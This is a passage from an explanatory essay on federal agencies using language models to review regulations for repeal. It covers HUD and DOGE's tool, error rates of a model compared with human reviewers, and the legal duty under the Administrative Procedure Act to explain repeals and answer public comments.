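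People also miss errors when they have no model to defer to. In an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference, also cited by Kim and colleagues, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted into a paper. GPT-4 could identify some flaws of this kind. So an expert's signature may not be a good safeguard even if the expert pays attention. An agency can test its reviewers by inserting a few recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counting how many they reject.

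According to Kim and colleagues' review of earlier research, AI assistance can bias people's judgments and encourage them to rely on it too much, but in some settings it helps them judge better. It may also make people feel less accountable, which can lower the quality of their work. The studies they reviewed cover several kinds of work, and the results may not apply to officials reviewing regulations.

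People also don't automatically do what a model suggests. At another AI conference in 2025, reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews, and only 27% of them made revisions, which made their reviews longer and more informative. Ignoring that feedback took no effort, whereas rejecting a recommendation took HUD's staff extra work. If HUD had required a written reason for every deletion and none for keeping a rule, tired or busy staff would have made the opposite mistake of keeping too many rules. That mistake is usually safer, because an agency can still repeal a rule the next year.

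### One model making 1,000 decisions

An agency that replaces many reviewers with one model also changes how its mistakes are distributed. Suppose it has 1,000 rules, 500 good ones that should stay and 500 bad ones that should go. If many reviewers work separately, and each is right 90% of the time and equally likely to make either kind of mistake, they will delete about 50 good rules and keep about 50 bad ones. A single model that also judges 900 rules correctly, but leans towards deletion, might instead delete 100 good rules and keep no bad ones.

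| Who decides | Good rules deleted | Bad rules kept | Total deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| One model that leans towards deletion | 100 | 0 | 600 |

The model and the reviewers are both 90% accurate, but the model deletes twice as many good rules. The reviewers delete some good rules and keep some bad ones, and these mistakes cancel out in the total, although a tenant who loses the protection of a good rule isn't helped when a bad one survives elsewhere.

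Second opinions also help the reviewers more. If three of them judge each rule independently and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong decision is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The agency would make about 28 mistakes instead of 100. If the model repeats its mistakes, as the models in Yanjie He's test usually did, running it three times would leave nearly all 100 in place. Human sign-off can help only if reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the model, and they are more likely to make them when they see its recommendation first.

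Real reviewers are never fully independent of one another. They may have the same training and manager, and an instruction to treat elimination as the default would bias them all toward cutting. Thirty lawyers who followed that instruction could produce results much like those of the biased model.

A consistent mistake can be easier to correct. If the model wrongly treats a rule as unnecessary whenever the law says an agency "may" act, a lawyer who notices the pattern can search for that word and reconsider all the affected rules at once. The agency could find such patterns by having lawyers judge a random 100 of the 600 deletions, mixed with rules the model had kept, without seeing the model's recommendations. If the lawyers judged correctly, they would find about 17 good rules among the 100 deletions, more than enough to justify stopping the process.

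### The reasons the law requires

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, repealing a rule counts as rulemaking, so a federal agency must, with some exceptions, put a repeal through the same public comment process as a new rule. Spangher and colleagues note that courts have also read the act as requiring an explanation for each rule, and have overturned rules that lacked one.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to a repeal. A federal agency had dropped a rule that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it doubted that the seat belts would improve safety much. The court found the explanation inadequate, partly because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that repeals a rule therefore has to address obvious alternatives as well as explain what is wrong with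 the rule.

The word "delete" in a spreadsheet meets none of these requirements. HUD staff had to explain why a rule should stay, although the law requires an explanation for removing one. A completed spreadsheet would therefore have contained no reasons for the repeals that HUD would need to defend in court.

A language model can also write the explanation, probably a fluent one. But courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so HUD would have to defend whatever the model wrote. If the model claimed that a smoke alarm rule duplicates state laws, and ten states had no such law, the repeal would rest on a false statement. Officials therefore have to check that the explanation is accurate before they adopt it. They also have to check that it gives their actual reasons, since a model can write a plausible case for a decision made on other grounds.

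DOGE wanted the tool to assess legal compliance using *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. This 2024 Supreme Court decision requires courts to decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its legal authority, without deferring to the agency just because a law is unclear. A former Department of Labor employee told FedScoop that the decision describes only vaguely how Congress can give agencies discretion, and that a language model couldn't make reasoned judgments about it. The vagueness is a good reason for caution, but the evidence doesn't establish that models can't make such judgments, because they have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and no published test covers this task. A model could at least list the arguments on each side for a lawyer to assess, which would be more useful than a one-word verdict on a question that judges may decide either way.

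Agencies must answer significant comments even if they reject them. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. DOGE estimated in its slides that SweetREX would cut the time needed to analyse and review more than 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4.

Both figures look too low for a serious review. Reading 100,000 comments in 36 hours would allow 1.3 seconds for each. Many comments are copies of a campaign letter, which reduces the work, but the former Labor Department employee said the review often took weeks even for rules the department wanted to finish quickly. If so, a tool could save far more time than DOGE claimed. But in 2.4 hours, staff reading one comment a minute would get through only 144.

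A model can sort comments, as Consult does, and also draft replies. Officials still have to decide which arguments are significant, and a point that only one person raised may be among them. Someone at HUD would have to check whether that point is right and, if so, change the proposal. A draft reply that thanks the person and restates the department's policy wouldn't be enough.
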